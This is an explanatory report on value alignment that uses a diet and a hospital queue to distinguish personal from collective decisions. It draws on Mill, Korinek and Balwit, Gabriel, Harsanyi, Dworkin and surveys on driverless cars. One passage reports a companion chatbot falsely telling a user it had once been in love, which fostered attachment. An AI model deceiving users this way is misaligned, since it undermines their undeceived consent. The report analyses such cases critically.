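# Personal and collective decisions in the design of value-aligned AI

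## What an AI designer has to specify, and for whom

Value alignment is the project of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act according to human values. What that takes depends on whom a system serves. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to plan her diet. She will eat the meals herself, and if the plan is too strict or too dull, she can ask for another. Now suppose her city's health department asks the same assistant to set rules for how the city's hospitals rank patients waiting for treatment. Those rules will apply to everyone who falls ill there, including residents who think they are unfair.

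A woman's diet is a personal decision, meaning that its main effects fall on the person who makes it, or on others who have agreed to bear them. A city's hospital rules are a collective decision, because they fix one outcome for many people, including those who disagree. Either kind of decision can be important or trivial. A diet can be a matter of life and death for a diabetic, and a city can decide collectively on the colour of its hospital forms. The distinction matters to a designer because it affects whom to consult. The woman can settle most questions about her diet by answering them, but no one person in the city can settle the hospital rules that way. A patient in constant pain, a man who has waited eleven months for a new hip and a nurse on the emergency ward may each know exactly what they want from the rules, and want different things.

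### Preferences, numbers and votes

Researchers do not agree on what "value alignment" means. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that some definitions set a broad goal without any direction for reaching it, one concerns preferences between norms, and several papers on the subject contain no definition at all. Much of the difficulty is that the word "values" is too imprecise to build a machine to match. One prominent way around this is to define a person's values through their preferences, an approach that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory.

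A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, write A > B when someone prefers outcome A to outcome B. A utility function gives every option a score, with higher scores for preferred options. If the woman likes lentil soup better than an omelette and an omelette better than bran, the scores 7, 5 and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 70, 50 and 10, because only the order matters here. Scores are convenient because much of machine learning consists of adjusting a system to make some number as high as possible.

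Every utility function implies a set of preferences, but some sets of preferences fit no utility function. The preferences have to be complete (a person can compare any two meals), transitive (if she prefers soup to omelette and omelette to bran, she prefers soup to bran) and continuous (a tiny change in a meal does not abruptly reverse a clear preference). For example, a heart patient might always pick the meal with less salt and let taste decide only between meals with exactly equal salt. A utility function would have to give each level of salt its own range of numbers, so that meals within that level could be ranked by taste, and no two ranges could overlap. Salt varies continuously, and it has more levels than the number line has room for separate ranges, so no utility function fits his preferences. Real people's preferences are messier. Korinek and Balwit cite psychological work on how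 people weigh conflicting goals, with weights that shift over time, and warn that the resulting behaviour may fit no utility function at all.

All this concerns one person. Preference aggregation means combining the preferences of several people into one ranking or choice, and an aggregation rule is the procedure that does the combining, such as majority voting. The rule can matter as much as the preferences. Suppose nine residents rank three ways of running the hospital queue:

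| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sickest first | Longest wait first | Greatest expected benefit first |
| 3 | Greatest expected benefit first | Longest wait first | Sickest first |
| 2 | Longest wait first | Greatest expected benefit first | Sickest first |

If the city counts only first choices, "sickest first" wins with four votes, even though a majority of residents like it least. If residents with the same preferences instead vote on the options two at a time, "longest wait first" wins, even though it has the fewest first choices. It beats "sickest first" by five to four and "greatest expected benefit first" by six to three.

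Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also reports that philosophers increasingly question the assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is thereby aligned with their values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a related complaint that it is hard to separate values from other signals using preference orderings and utility functions. A dieter who reaches for cake at midnight reveals a preference that she may wish she hadn't acted on. The problem is worse for the hospital, because a resident who ranks "longest wait first" at the top may be expressing a view about fairness or may simply want treatment for a bad hip.

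### Three steps from a wish to an action

Developers commonly give today's AI systems goals in two ways. One is to write principles in ordinary language and train the system to follow them. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers to the same request and training pushes the system towards the kind of answer they picked. Both methods leave someone choosing on behalf of others, since whoever writes a constitution decides which principles go in, and the developer decides whose comparisons to collect.

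Korinek and Balwit divide alignment into three steps. They borrow from economics the terms "principal" for whoever delegates a task and "agent" for whoever takes it on, here the AI system.

1. The principal identifies the goal, working out what she wants.
2. The principal conveys the goal to the agent.
3. The agent translates the goal into actions.

Each step can fail on its own, and Korinek and Balwit give an example of each. A developer builds a recommendation system to maximise the time that users spend on a social network, and is dismayed when it also increases political polarisation. He identified his goal too narrowly. A man on his way to a party tells his phone to "call Jon", and it calls and wakes his boss at 11 p.m. instead of calling his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". He had the right goal but failed to convey it to the phone. Another developer wants a résumé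 screener without racial bias and removes race from the training data, but the system infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its hiring decisions are still biased. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of implementation.

The dieter can run into all three. She may ask to lose weight but forget to mention that she also wants Sunday lunch with her parents. She may ask for something "light", meaning easy to digest, and get something low in calories. Or the assistant may understand her correctly but add up the calories wrong.

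When the city is the principal, conveying a goal and acting on it remain much the same engineering problems. A hospital system can misread the word "urgent" just as a phone can misread "Jon". But identifying the goal changes, because it now involves everyone the system affects. Korinek and Balwit call alignment direct when the goals are the operator's and social when they are society's. The difference would vanish, they argue, if society had a complete and well-defined ranking of all the choices the system will face, and if society itself created, operated and fully controlled the system. Society would then be one more principal, like the dieter, and the designer could move straight to conveying the goal. Korinek and Balwit offer this case only as a benchmark. They think people are unlikely to agree on every outcome, even in a well-run democracy.

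Without the two assumptions, the designer faces work that the diet example doesn't involve. Someone has to choose an aggregation rule and decide who belongs to the principal, which certainly includes the city's residents but perhaps also commuters, or people in the next county who have no hospital of their own. The usual way of correcting mistakes also stops working. If the dieter rejects a plan, the assistant learns that it misjudged its principal, but a furious letter about the hospital queue is evidence only about the person who wrote it, and another resident may be furious about the opposite. A well-meaning official could try to avoid all this by telling the assistant what he believes the city wants. Korinek and Balwit argue that if he is wrong about society's preferences, or if those preferences later change, he has become a dictator, and without a democratic process there may be nothing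 to correct him.

The disagreement is easy to overstate. Almost everyone would treat a heart attack before a sprained wrist, and Korinek and Balwit expect societies to agree on how to rank many of the most important choices. A forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), is more pessimistic. It argues that people are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual, so aligning a system with humans in general will be very hard. Both views seem right for the hospitals, since people mostly agree on who belongs at the top of the queue, but the city still has to argue about the rules for patients further down.

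### How "human values" became a question

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California. The meeting produced 23 principles. One, titled "Value Alignment", is that designers should make sure the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems "align with human values throughout their operation", but it does not specify whose values.

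Ariel Conn of the Institute then interviewed some of the signatories. In *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, Conn (2017) reports that the wording changes they proposed concerned other parts of the sentence. Yoshua Bengio thought "assured" promised too much, and Toby Walsh wanted to strike "highly" because even systems with little autonomy should be aligned. Some did see a problem with "human values". Stefano Ermon called defining them the real challenge because cultures and backgrounds differ so much, and Roman Yampolskiy added that even shared values change over time. Francesca Rossi was more hopeful and wanted research on how to embed the values that people do agree on. Conn closed with questions for readers, including how an AI system could be aligned "with you and everyone else in the world at the same time". She asked about personal assistants alongside AI in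 medicine and policing, without suggesting that they might need different kinds of answer.

The Institute was also mapping the research field. Its technical map, the *AI Safety Research Landscape*, is based on a long survey by Richard Mallah, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). In a three-sentence entry on "Human Preference Aggregation", Mallah describes whether and how one can combine the preferences and values of several people as an open question, and adds that much of the work on teaching values to machines depends on a fair and coherent way to do it. Helists this problem under foundations, among the unsolved problems of ethical theory, whereas he lists learning the values of a system's operator under validation, among the techniques.

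A second map, the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment Research Landscape*, covers more than engineering. Its introduction describes three things to solve: intelligence itself, the ends at which people aim it, and the social and political context, rules and policies around it. The introduction does not distinguish individual from collective decisions or mention biotechnology or nuclear energy. The blog Ethical Psychology lists seven branches for the Institute's map of interdisciplinary issues. Five match the main divisions of Mallah's survey, and the other two are ethics and governance. A volunteer who worked on a successor to the map recalls in a forum thread, *Updates on FLI's value aligment map*, that the project wound down and that he stopped in April 2021.

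The question of who decides came up most directly at a workshop that the Institute held with the Berggruen Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research in Long Beach, California, in December 2017. The programme, *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* (Perry, 2017), included a session called "Whose values? Which Values?". Participants were to discuss who should have decision rights when values conflict, when people differ in their sensitivity to risk, or when serious uncertainty remains. In the introduction, Perry also asks how to determine, socially and politically, "who is included in preference aggregation and who is not".

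In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018), two months after the workshop, Perry said that the participants could not agree even on minimal conditions for safely deploying artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most tasks. Chita-Tegmark remembered a roboticist who told the ethicists there that he just wanted them to say what to implement. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, he was ready to build and was waiting for someone else to finish identifying the goal. The designer of a diet planner can reasonably wait for a goal, because the user can supply it. The ethicists had no goal to give him for society as a whole, and it is not obvious that expertise in ethics would entitle them to choose one.

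In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, separates the technical question of how to encode values so that a system reliably does what it ought to do from the normative question of which values to encode. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical question first and add the values later, as many would like to. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, which maximises total happiness. Rights fit less well, because they are claims that individuals hold against the collective and are hard to add up. A hospital system that maximises the total years of life it saves might keep passing over a severely disabled man, which a right to equal treatment would forbid whatever the total. If Gabriel is correct,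 the choice of training method may already affect who is treated first, before anyone in the city has voted on how to order the queue.

He is equally sceptical that a system could pick up its values by watching people. The designer would still have to choose which people to watch, and whether to leave out those who behave unethically. The data would also show only what people do and believe, and people may be mistaken.

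Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral theory. The aim is to prevent some people from imposing their views on the rest. In a summary of the paper, Google DeepMind (2020) describes two ways to find such principles. One is to consider which principles people would choose in a hypothetical situation, and Google DeepMind suggests that they would plausibly want AI to be safe, open to human control and widely beneficial. The other draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Here Google DeepMind considers voting and broad public deliberation more promising than mathematically merging everyone's preferences, because they reflect the value of equality and could give the principles wide legitimacy.

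This improves on "human values" because people who will never agree about the hospital queue may still agree on a fair way to decide about it. But the designer still faces disagreement over which procedure is fair. Of the nine residents in the table, the four who want the sickest treated first gain by insisting on counting first choices, and the other five gain by insisting on voting on two options at a time. Anyone who can predict a procedure's result has a reason to call the procedure fair or unfair depending on whether they like that result.

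## How to tell a personal decision from a collective one

Many decisions fall between the personal, such as a woman's diet, and the collective, such as how a city runs its hospital queue. If the woman also cooks for her husband and two children, her diet is partly their business. Philosophers have argued for more than a century and a half about where a person's own business ends, and much of the argument goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

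### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that society may force an adult to do something, or to stop doing it, only to prevent harm to others. He applied this rule, known as the harm principle, to public opinion as well as to law, since neighbours can also make someone's life miserable. Someone's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them. Others may warn them, argue with them and beg them to stop, but the choice remains theirs. Mill excluded children and, in a passage few would defend now, whole societies he considered "backward".

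The standard objection is that almost everything a person does affects someone else. Mill himself set it out in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. A man who ruins his health hurts the people who depend on him, can do less for everyone else, and may set a bad example. According to Gray's *Mill* (1979), the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen thought that dividing acts that concern oneself from acts that concern others was like dividing acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space. If Stephen was right, the principle may protect nothing. Gray adds that it could even enlarge the state's powers, because people harm each other in small ways all the time.

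Mill counted conduct as private if it affects only the person himself "directly, and in the first instance", and he granted that it may then affect others. He cared about whether it breaks a definite duty or does definite damage. Mill would allow the law to punish a man who drinks until he can't support his children. But the offence is the failure to support them, and it would be the same if he had lost the money on a sensible investment. Similarly, Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty but would not punish anyone simply for being drunk. If a man's drinking breaks no specific duty and does no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except himself, Mill thought that society could bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

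A century later the scholar J. C. Rees developed this into a more general reply. Gray credits him with the most influential version, which separates acts that affect other people from acts that affect their interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* narrows harm further, to setbacks to interests that a person has a right to. Suppose two nurses apply for one post. The nurse who doesn't get it is worse off, but she had a right to compete fairly, not a right to the job, so nobody has harmed her in Mill's sense.

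Disapproval doesn't count as harm either. If a man's neighbours find his conduct foolish or wrong, one might treat their distress as a small harm that his freedom outweighs. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* argues that Mill's view was stronger: such conduct does them no harm, so there is nothing to weigh. (The economist Amartya Sen later proved a theorem about what happens when a collective choice does count such preferences.)

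Consent can also make a decision personal. Mill counted conduct that affects other people as private if they take part with "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". A boxer with a broken nose has been injured, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he can't fairly complain, because he accepted the risk when he entered the ring. The requirement that consent be undeceived will matter for AI systems that know a great deal about the people they talk to.

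These replies answer Stephen, I think it is fair to say, only up to a point.

Someone still has to decide which interests count as rights. Mill also accepted a definite risk of damage as grounds for interference without saying how likely the damage must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this threshold should fall as the possible harm grows, so a small chance of killing a neighbour could justify a rule even if the same chance of waking him would not. Even when conduct harms others, Mill thought society could decide to leave it alone, for instance because a ban would do more damage than the conduct.

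### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit apply a similar distinction to AI in economic terms. They say that an AI system causes an externality when it affects people without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. Examples include spying on people and tricking them into buying things. The concept is wider than Mill's idea of harm because it also covers benefits, such as those of a research tool whose discoveries help far more people than its developer could charge, and losses that come through market prices, such as falling wages when AI systems replace workers.

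Direct alignment ignores externalities, while social alignment counts the welfare of everyone the system affects. Korinek and Balwit show the difference with a second version of their story about the social network whose recommendation system increases political polarisation. This time the developer, Mark, learns of the polarisation but is not dismayed and carries on.

The software and the damage could be the same in both versions. If Mark is dismayed, the system has failed him, which Korinek and Balwit call a failure of direct alignment. If he doesn't care, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social. Better engineering would help Mark in the first case, but in the second it could make him more dangerous, because he would get even more of what he asked for.

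People who have never opened an account still have to live with the politics that Mark's system helps to produce. He might reply that his users chose to join, but even they may not have known what they were joining. He has in effect made a collective decision alone, like a man who sets the noise level for his whole street by playing music from his balcony at two in the morning.

Korinek and Balwit want society to weigh the benefits of AI systems against their harms rather than eliminate every externality, and they expect some systems to be worth having even if they displace some jobs. They also discuss two companies whose AI systems compete. Each improvement by one company takes customers from the other, which is a large externality, but most societies allow competition within the law because consumers benefit. A company's system can therefore be socially aligned even if it ruins a competitor.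 Mill reached much the same conclusion by denying that the loser had a right to win, whereas Korinek and Balwit rely on what society has agreed to permit, which makes the permission itself a collective decision.

"Society" can also mean groups of different sizes. Korinek and Balwit describe three nested spheres:

- The group, such as a club, a university, a company or a city.
- The country, which makes most of the laws.
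- The world, where they look for goals on which humanity broadly agrees, such as avoiding human extinction and keeping people involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons.

A system can be aligned in one sphere and misaligned in a larger one. For example, a hospital ward's AI assistant might recommend early discharge whenever beds run short. The staff may all be happy with it while care homes across the city fill up with people who are still ill. A larger sphere would include those people, but larger groups generally agree on less and leave more pairs of options unranked. Calling a decision "collective" is therefore incomplete without saying which group it belongs to.

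### Five questions

The five questions below are this report's synthesis of these writers' arguments. None of the writers offers a checklist for telling the two kinds of decision apart.

1. Who bears the effects? Both the harm principle and the concept of an externality start here. Risks count, but mere disapproval does not.
2. Have those people consented? They must have had a real choice and known what they were agreeing to.
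3. Can the outcome differ from person to person? Mill thought that people need general rules in their dealings with each other, so that they know what to expect, but can each go their own way in their own concerns.
4. Can anyone opt out? Mill treated conduct as private if it need not affect other adults "unless they like".
5. Can the decision be reversed? Mill made an exception to his own principle for a man who wants to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end his freedom to make any later choice.

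The diet and the hospital queue give nearly opposite answers:

| Question | The woman's diet | The hospital queue |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the effects? | Mostly the woman | Every patient |
| Have they consented? | Yes, she asked for the plan | Some have, but others object |
| Can the outcome differ? | Yes, her neighbour can eat something else | No, moving one patient up moves another down |
| Can anyone opt out? | Yes, at any meal | Only people who can afford care elsewhere |
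| Can it be reversed? | Usually | The city can change the rule, but not bring back a patient who died waiting |

Whether a decision is personal depends on whom it affects and whether they consent. If it isn't personal, a designer could still let people choose separately as long as the outcome can vary from person to person. Otherwise, the designer has to find one answer for everyone. Whether people can opt out of a decision or reverse it has more to do with how bad a mistake would be. For example, getting a tattoo is a personal decision even though it is hard to reverse, and choosing the colour of the hospital forms is collective even though it is easy to change later.

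The answers come in degrees, and there is no formula for adding them up. It also helps to ask whose decision it is. The woman's decision about what to eat is separate from the company's decision about how her assistant talks about food to all its users, even though both are about diets.

### Four hard cases

Decisions about the same subject can be personal or collective, as vaccination shows. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so an adult who refuses a tetanus vaccine mostly endangers himself. Measles does spread, so an adult who refuses a measles vaccine may infect a baby who is too young to have it. The baby has not consented to that risk and can't opt out of it. Each adult can choose whether to be vaccinated, but everyone in town lives with the same level of measles.

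Measles therefore looks collective, but one refusal makes very little difference to a large town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem for public goods in general, which are benefits such as defence or sanitation that many people contribute to and everyone shares. If one person fails to contribute, the loss is tiny and falls on no one in particular, whereas Mill wanted an identifiable victim or a definite duty. The problem remains on a broader reading of his principle, which lets society prevent harm even when the person it restrains would not be the cause. That reading can explain why Mill would let the law hold a passer-by responsible for leaving a child to drown, although the child is no worse off than if the passer-by had stayed at home. But that case has an identifiable victim, unlike a single failure to contribute to a public good.

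One possible answer is that the harm principle protects only basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the freedom to choose one's way of life. Society could then make people pay for drains without showing that each unpaid bill harms someone. This answer works less well for compulsory vaccination, because Mill also held that a person is sovereign over his own body. The five questions show that the town has a legitimate interest in measles vaccination, but not whether it should persuade, pay or compel people to get vaccinated.

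A companion chatbot looks more like the diet. An adult who wants someone to talk to in the evening can choose its name, its humour and how often it asks about his day. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) links such systems to both better emotional support and unhealthy attachment, and cites evidence that users of Replika and Character.AI were falling in love with their chatbots. It also describes a chatbot that told a person it had once been in love but that distance had ended the relationship. Someone who becomes attached to a chatbot because of such stories has not given the undeceived consent that Mill required.

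Opting out may also become harder with time. The man can easily delete the app on the first evening, but after two years he may not be able to bring himself to do it. This is far from slavery, and Mill's exception doesn't justify taking the chatbot away. But the difficulty of leaving does separate the man's decision to have a companion from the company's decisions about how to design it. If the company makes leaving painful, it does so to him and its other customers, and society can regulate that without deciding for any of them whether to have a companion. Children are an easier case, because Mill's principle never covered them.

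Suppose a resident asks an assistant for a persuasive letter against the hospital rules, to sign and send to the city council. The letter is meant to affect other people. Mill admitted that publishing an opinion concerns others, but he thought it should be protected because it was inseparable in practice from freedom of thought. The councillors can also read the letter and disagree. Her letter only contributes to the collective decision about the queue rules, and she needs nobody's permission to send it.

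The answer changes if she asks for 500 letters from 500 invented patients. The councillors would be acting on false information, and the letters from real patients would count for less. Kirk and colleagues list targeted disinformation and political persuasion among the possible misuses of personalised models, and regard hidden influence as particularly damaging. The two requests differ in deception and scale, so a rule about political topics would not distinguish between them.

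Kirk and colleagues also mention a possible requirement that a model present several viewpoints on contentious topics, such as whether to legalise cannabis. That makes sense for a resident who wants to know what to think about the hospital rules, but it would be strange to impose it on her letter, which is supposed to argue for one side.

The last case involves choices that are harmless one by one but not when millions of people make them. Suppose a choice in a city of a million people gains whoever makes it £5 and costs every resident a thousandth of a penny. Nobody will notice the cost of one choice, though it adds up to £10 across the city. If all million residents make the choice, each gains £5 and loses £10. Yet every choice would pass Mill's test, because no single one does any perceptible hurt.

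Language models may be softening public debate. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of language models. A student who softens one essay harms nobody, but if most people in a country softened their opinions in the same way, its public debate might have poorer arguments. The evidence covers only essays, so the effect on national politics is a guess. Gârbacea also worries about the opposite danger, that each user's system will confirm what that user already believes and people will lose the common knowledge they need to argue productively.

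Scale can also remove a limit that nobody had to write into law. Korinek and Balwit observe that governments used to reserve surveillance for high-value targets because it took so much labour, which would have made a law against mass surveillance redundant. AI systems can now do much of that work cheaply, so the limit has to come from the law.

In such cases, it is useful for a designer to examine each setting as a decision, because one default can affect every conversation a system has. While the student chooses how to phrase one essay, a developer who makes "balanced" the default tone chooses for millions of students, and the five questions apply to that choice too.

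### What a system may adapt to its user

Personalisation, which means letting a system behave differently for different users according to their preferences, is an obvious way to handle personal decisions. Gârbacea argues that it can help people with unusual preferences without making the system worse for anyone else. This is plausible for tone or length, since one user's short answers don't make another's any shorter. But she doesn't think that everything should adapt, and she sorts a system's behaviour into three categories:

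| Category | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly appropriate to personalise | Tone, length, format, level of expertise | The effects are mainly on the user |
| Requires safeguards | Value-laden topics, emotionally charged contexts, vulnerable users | Personalisation may reinforce harmful patterns |
| Must remain universal | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties | The effects reach other people |

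The division between effects on the user and effects on others is close to Mill's, but not everything in the table fits it. Suppose a man wants his assistant to confirm a family story that his grandfather played football for Brazil. If he keeps the story to himself, hardly anyone else is affected, so a better reason for telling him the truth is that people can't make their own decisions well on false information. Accuracy then protects personal choice as well as third parties. Both reasons apply to measles, because a false answer about how the disease spreads misleads the person who asked and endangers a neighbor's baby.

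Gârbacea also says that content that could harm users themselves should stay restricted regardless of their preferences, which is harder to reconcile with the harm principle. If the dieter demands a plan with dangerously few calories, Mill would let the assistant warn her and argue with her, but he would not let anyone force her to eat. A company could answer that refusing to write the plan forces nothing on her, and Mill did allow people to keep their distance from conduct they dislike. That answer is good when she can easily go elsewhere, but it weakens if two or three companies supply nearly everyone's assistant and all of them refuse, since their policies would then work much like a law.

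The companion chatbot and the political letter both belong in the middle category. There Gârbacea would permit personalisation only if users can see how it works and keep control over it, and if the system has active constraints against reinforcing bias or harm. Users should be able to inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and start again. These controls make it easier to opt out and to reverse a choice, but clearing the system's record of a user doesn't restore her earlier opinions. This limit matters because Gârbacea warns that a system might slowly shift its users' preferences in a commercially or politically useful direction and then appear to be serving them.

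Her remedy is to make sure people also encounter views they don't share. She points out that many people would rather not live in a filter bubble, so the remedy is part of what they want. If a user wants only agreement, anyone imposing the remedy would have to justify it by its benefits to others or admit to overruling him for his own good.

Kirk and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2023, when the best-known chatbots did not yet adapt to each user's feedback on a large scale. They thought that a user might reasonably have a rude or sarcastic model, while a racist or extremist one would risk serious harm to others. Where Gârbacea sorts behaviour mainly by its effects, they sort it by who sets the limits:

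- Tier One contains restrictions that nobody further down can change. They cover content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence, and the company that provides the model must apply them.
- Tier Two contains restrictions and requirements that the model provider, or a company building an application on the model, chooses to add. A company might require its own house style, for example.
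- Tier Three contains the user's preferences, which apply only within the limits of the other two tiers.

If the hospitals bought an assistant under this scheme, a patient could ask for simpler language, the hospitals could forbid it to give diagnoses, and neither could make it produce illegal threats. The scheme specifies who sets each rule, which Gârbacea's table doesn't do. But Kirk and colleagues say they have not worked out the principles for assigning restrictions to tiers. Existing law supplies some of the Tier One restrictions, but they leave open how providers should decide the rest.

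### Who draws the line

Kirk and colleagues call deciding the limits of personalisation "inherently a normative decision", and it also seems to be a collective one under the five questions. A limit on what an assistant will do applies to all its users, including those who disagree with the limit, and it also affects people who never use the assistant. Yet their scheme gives companies much of the power. A restriction that a model provider adopts in Tier Two binds every application built on the model and every user of those applications. Kirk and colleagues see this as both an opportunity and a threat. They assume that providers will act in good faith or that governments will regulate them, and concede that anyone with enough skill and computing power could run an openly released model without the limits.

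If existing social norms draw the line between personal and collective decisions, they can justify interfering in people's private lives, as critics of Rees noticed. Rees thought that interests depend on social recognition, because otherwise any passing wish could count as one. Gray illustrates the problem with a puritan who claims an interest in the moral environment in which his children grow up. If enough of his neighbours recognise that interest, other people's private lives start to harm it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that the harm principle would then protect only what the prevailing norms already allowed. D. G. Brown tried to avoid this by defining interests through facts about what is good for a person, without relying on social approval. That would stop the puritan from creating a new interest by gathering supporters, although people also disagree about what is good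 for them.

Mill trusted a majority more on questions of duty to others, where people judge how some conduct would affect themselves, than on private conduct, where they judge what is good for someone else. By that reasoning, a developer should take it seriously when residents say that invented letters would drown out their own, but give much less weight to their views on whether a lonely man ought to have a chatbot for company. The developer still has to decide whether a question concerns duty to others or private conduct, and the public may dispute that decision too.

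Gârbacea proposes to make the limits legitimate through open deliberation and procedures that let people contest the result, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. She doesn't specify who should take part. A city could reasonably run the procedure for a hospital assistant, but a general assistant has users in many countries, and Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less. A worldwide rule might cover only the most serious dangers and leave the companion chatbot to national law. A developer who releases a system without limits has also decided what it may do, on behalf of everyone it affects.

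## What people want for themselves and what they want as a rule for all

If a decision is collective, a designer can start by asking the people it affects what they want. But a person can honestly want one thing for themselves and another as a rule for everyone. A man who has waited eleven months for a new hip would like the hospital to call him tomorrow. If asked how the hospital should rank patients in general, he may say that it should treat heart attacks first and that hip replacements can wait. A designer who collects only the first kind of answer will build a different system from one who collects only the second.

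### Two preferences in one person

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences from her ethical preferences. Her subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, and they can include concern for her family as well as for herself. Her ethical preferences are those she has when she makes herself judge impartially. To find them, she can imagine having an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, if her impartial preferences are rational, they rank outcomes by the average of everyone's utility.

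Suppose one queue rule gives a heart patient a utility of 100 and the man with the bad hip 60, while another gives them 20 and 90. The man's subjective preference is for the second rule, which gives him 30 more points. If he didn't know which patient he would be, he would choose the first rule, because its average utility is 80 and the second rule's is 55.

*At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), by the philosopher Mark Sagoff, begins in Lewiston, New York, where the federal government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. Parents there were terrified to learn of leukaemia among local children, and officials told them that their fears had no basis. Sagoff holds that people approach such questions as citizens, whereas economists tend to treat people as consumers. A consumer wants things for herself, and what she would pay for them is a fair measure of how much she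 wants them, while a citizen judges what her community ought to do. If a mother in Lewiston says that the government was wrong to bury the waste there, others can accept or dispute her claim, but asking what she would pay to have the waste removed doesn't test it.

A hospital official following Harsanyi would therefore estimate how much each treatment matters to each patient and take the average. An official following Sagoff would instead listen to arguments about who should be treated first, and a good argument made by one resident could outweigh a bad one made by fifty.

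The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different worry in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He separated personal preferences, about what someone will have or do, from external preferences, about what other people should have or do. Suppose a city can afford either an addiction clinic, which 40 residents would use, or a sports injury clinic, which 30 would use. Another 20 would use neither but favor the sports clinic because they think addicts deserve nothing. The addiction clinic wins by 40 to 30 if the city counts only personal preferences, but loses by 50 to 40 if it counts external ones too. Dworkin thought this was a kind of double counting, since the athletes get their own votes and those of people who take their side. The addicts lose because other people think less of them, even though the procedure was supposed to treat everyone as equals.

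His worry applies to kind preferences too. A healthy resident who wants the sickest treated first is also expressing a preference about what others should have. Excluding every such preference would exclude most of what Sagoff's citizen has to say. The two positions are compatible, though, if the city weighs her view as a reason instead of adding it to a total.

### The self-driving car surveys

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked the same people both kinds of question. Between June and November 2015, they ran six online surveys of 1,928 US residents in total, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid 25 cents each. The surveys described a rare kind of crash in which a driverless car is about to hit people in the road and can save them only by swerving and killing its passenger. The researchers called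 a car "utilitarian" if it would minimize deaths, whoever died.

In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, of 451 people, only 23% on average approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the moral scale. They then rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers no matter what and 19 for the utilitarian one. Half of them therefore put their own likelihood of buying the utilitarian car at 19 or below.

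The split is clearest in the fourth survey, in which 267 people each divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, once for how moral the algorithms were, once for how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using them, and once for how likely they would be to buy a car that used them. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for use in the respondent's own.

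Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Suppose a crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and someone is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Her chance of dying is 1 in 11 if the car is utilitarian and 10 in 11 if it protects its passenger, so before she knows which person she is, she should want every car to be utilitarian. But a buyer chooses only her own car, and its setting affects her survival mainly when she is riding in it. She is therefore safer with the protective model, whatever other people buy. If everyone reasons this way, all the cars are protective and everyone is in more danger on foot.

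A law requiring every car to be utilitarian could solve the problem, but the participants didn't want one. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of a 0–100 scale in every scenario, even when an algorithm would save ten lives. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

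This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that each person is both a selfish consumer and a public-spirited citizen. A citizen who wanted only to minimise deaths, and expected the law to do so, would have supported it. Perhaps the participants distrusted the government, or thought that people may be morally obliged to do things that the law shouldn't force on them. Even someone thinking purely as a citizen can give different answers to "What do you think is right?" and "What should the law require?"

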